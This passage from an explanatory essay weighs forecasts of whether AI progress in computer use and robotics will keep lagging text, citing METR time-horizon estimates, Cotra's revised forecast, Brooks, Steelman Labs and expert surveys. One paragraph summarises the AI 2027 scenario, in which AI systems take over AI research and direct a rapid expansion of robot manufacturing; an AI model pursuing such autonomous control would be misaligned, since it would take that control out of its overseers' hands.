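The crash record and the suspension are compatible, because a car can be very safe on average and still handle an unusual closure badly. METR's 20-month doubling time for Tesla should not be applied to self-driving in general, since Tesla's figures track driver takeovers while Waymo's track crashes in driverless cars, and nobody has published a common measure for both.

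### Whether the lag will last

In July 2025, METR extrapolated that fields where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. This fits the view that other fields follow text after a fairly constant delay. The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. A two-minute horizon would grow in five years to 34 hours if it doubled every six months, about 1,100 hours if it doubled every four months, and only 16 minutes at Tesla's rate.

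The 2026 computer-use scores support a constant delay behind text for that field, but METR had almost no evidence about other fields with short horizons and did not know whether they would catch up or stagnate. Its benchmarks also favoured quick progress, because developers can easily train models on tasks that a computer can grade.

Others expect slower growth outside text. The clearest dated example is Brooks's forecast that robot dexterity will remain far below human level beyond 2036. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argued in July that larger models and more tokens were a dead end, because agents did well only in simplified environments and avoided using the screen when they could. The company gave no date for when progress would stall. Artificial Analysis' office results weaken its case because the models tested had to use the screen, but the tasks were much shorter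 and tidier than those in OSWorld 2.0.

Faster progress in text could also widen the gap. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her 14 January forecast of the longest software horizon at the end of the year, which had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March she considered this much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

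A third view is that AI will speed up AI research itself and let the other fields catch up. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and direct a rapid expansion of robot manufacturing in 2028. The group's later forecasting model is very sensitive to how quickly each further doubling of the horizon becomes easier. METR cautioned in January that changing this one assumption can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

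In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But faster progress in text does not by itself help other fields catch up. If text began doubling every two months while computer use kept doubling every four, a 50-fold gap would grow to 400-fold in a year. To catch up, a slower field needs AI researchers to relieve its bottlenecks, and software alone cannot collect robot demonstrations or data on rare events on the road.

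Models are also still weak at the parts of research that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are mostly text, so the difficulty of checking an answer may hold a field back as much as the kind of data it uses.

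Forecasts of general automation don't settle the disagreement. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The question excluded mainly physical work, so neither date applies to robots that cook or build houses.
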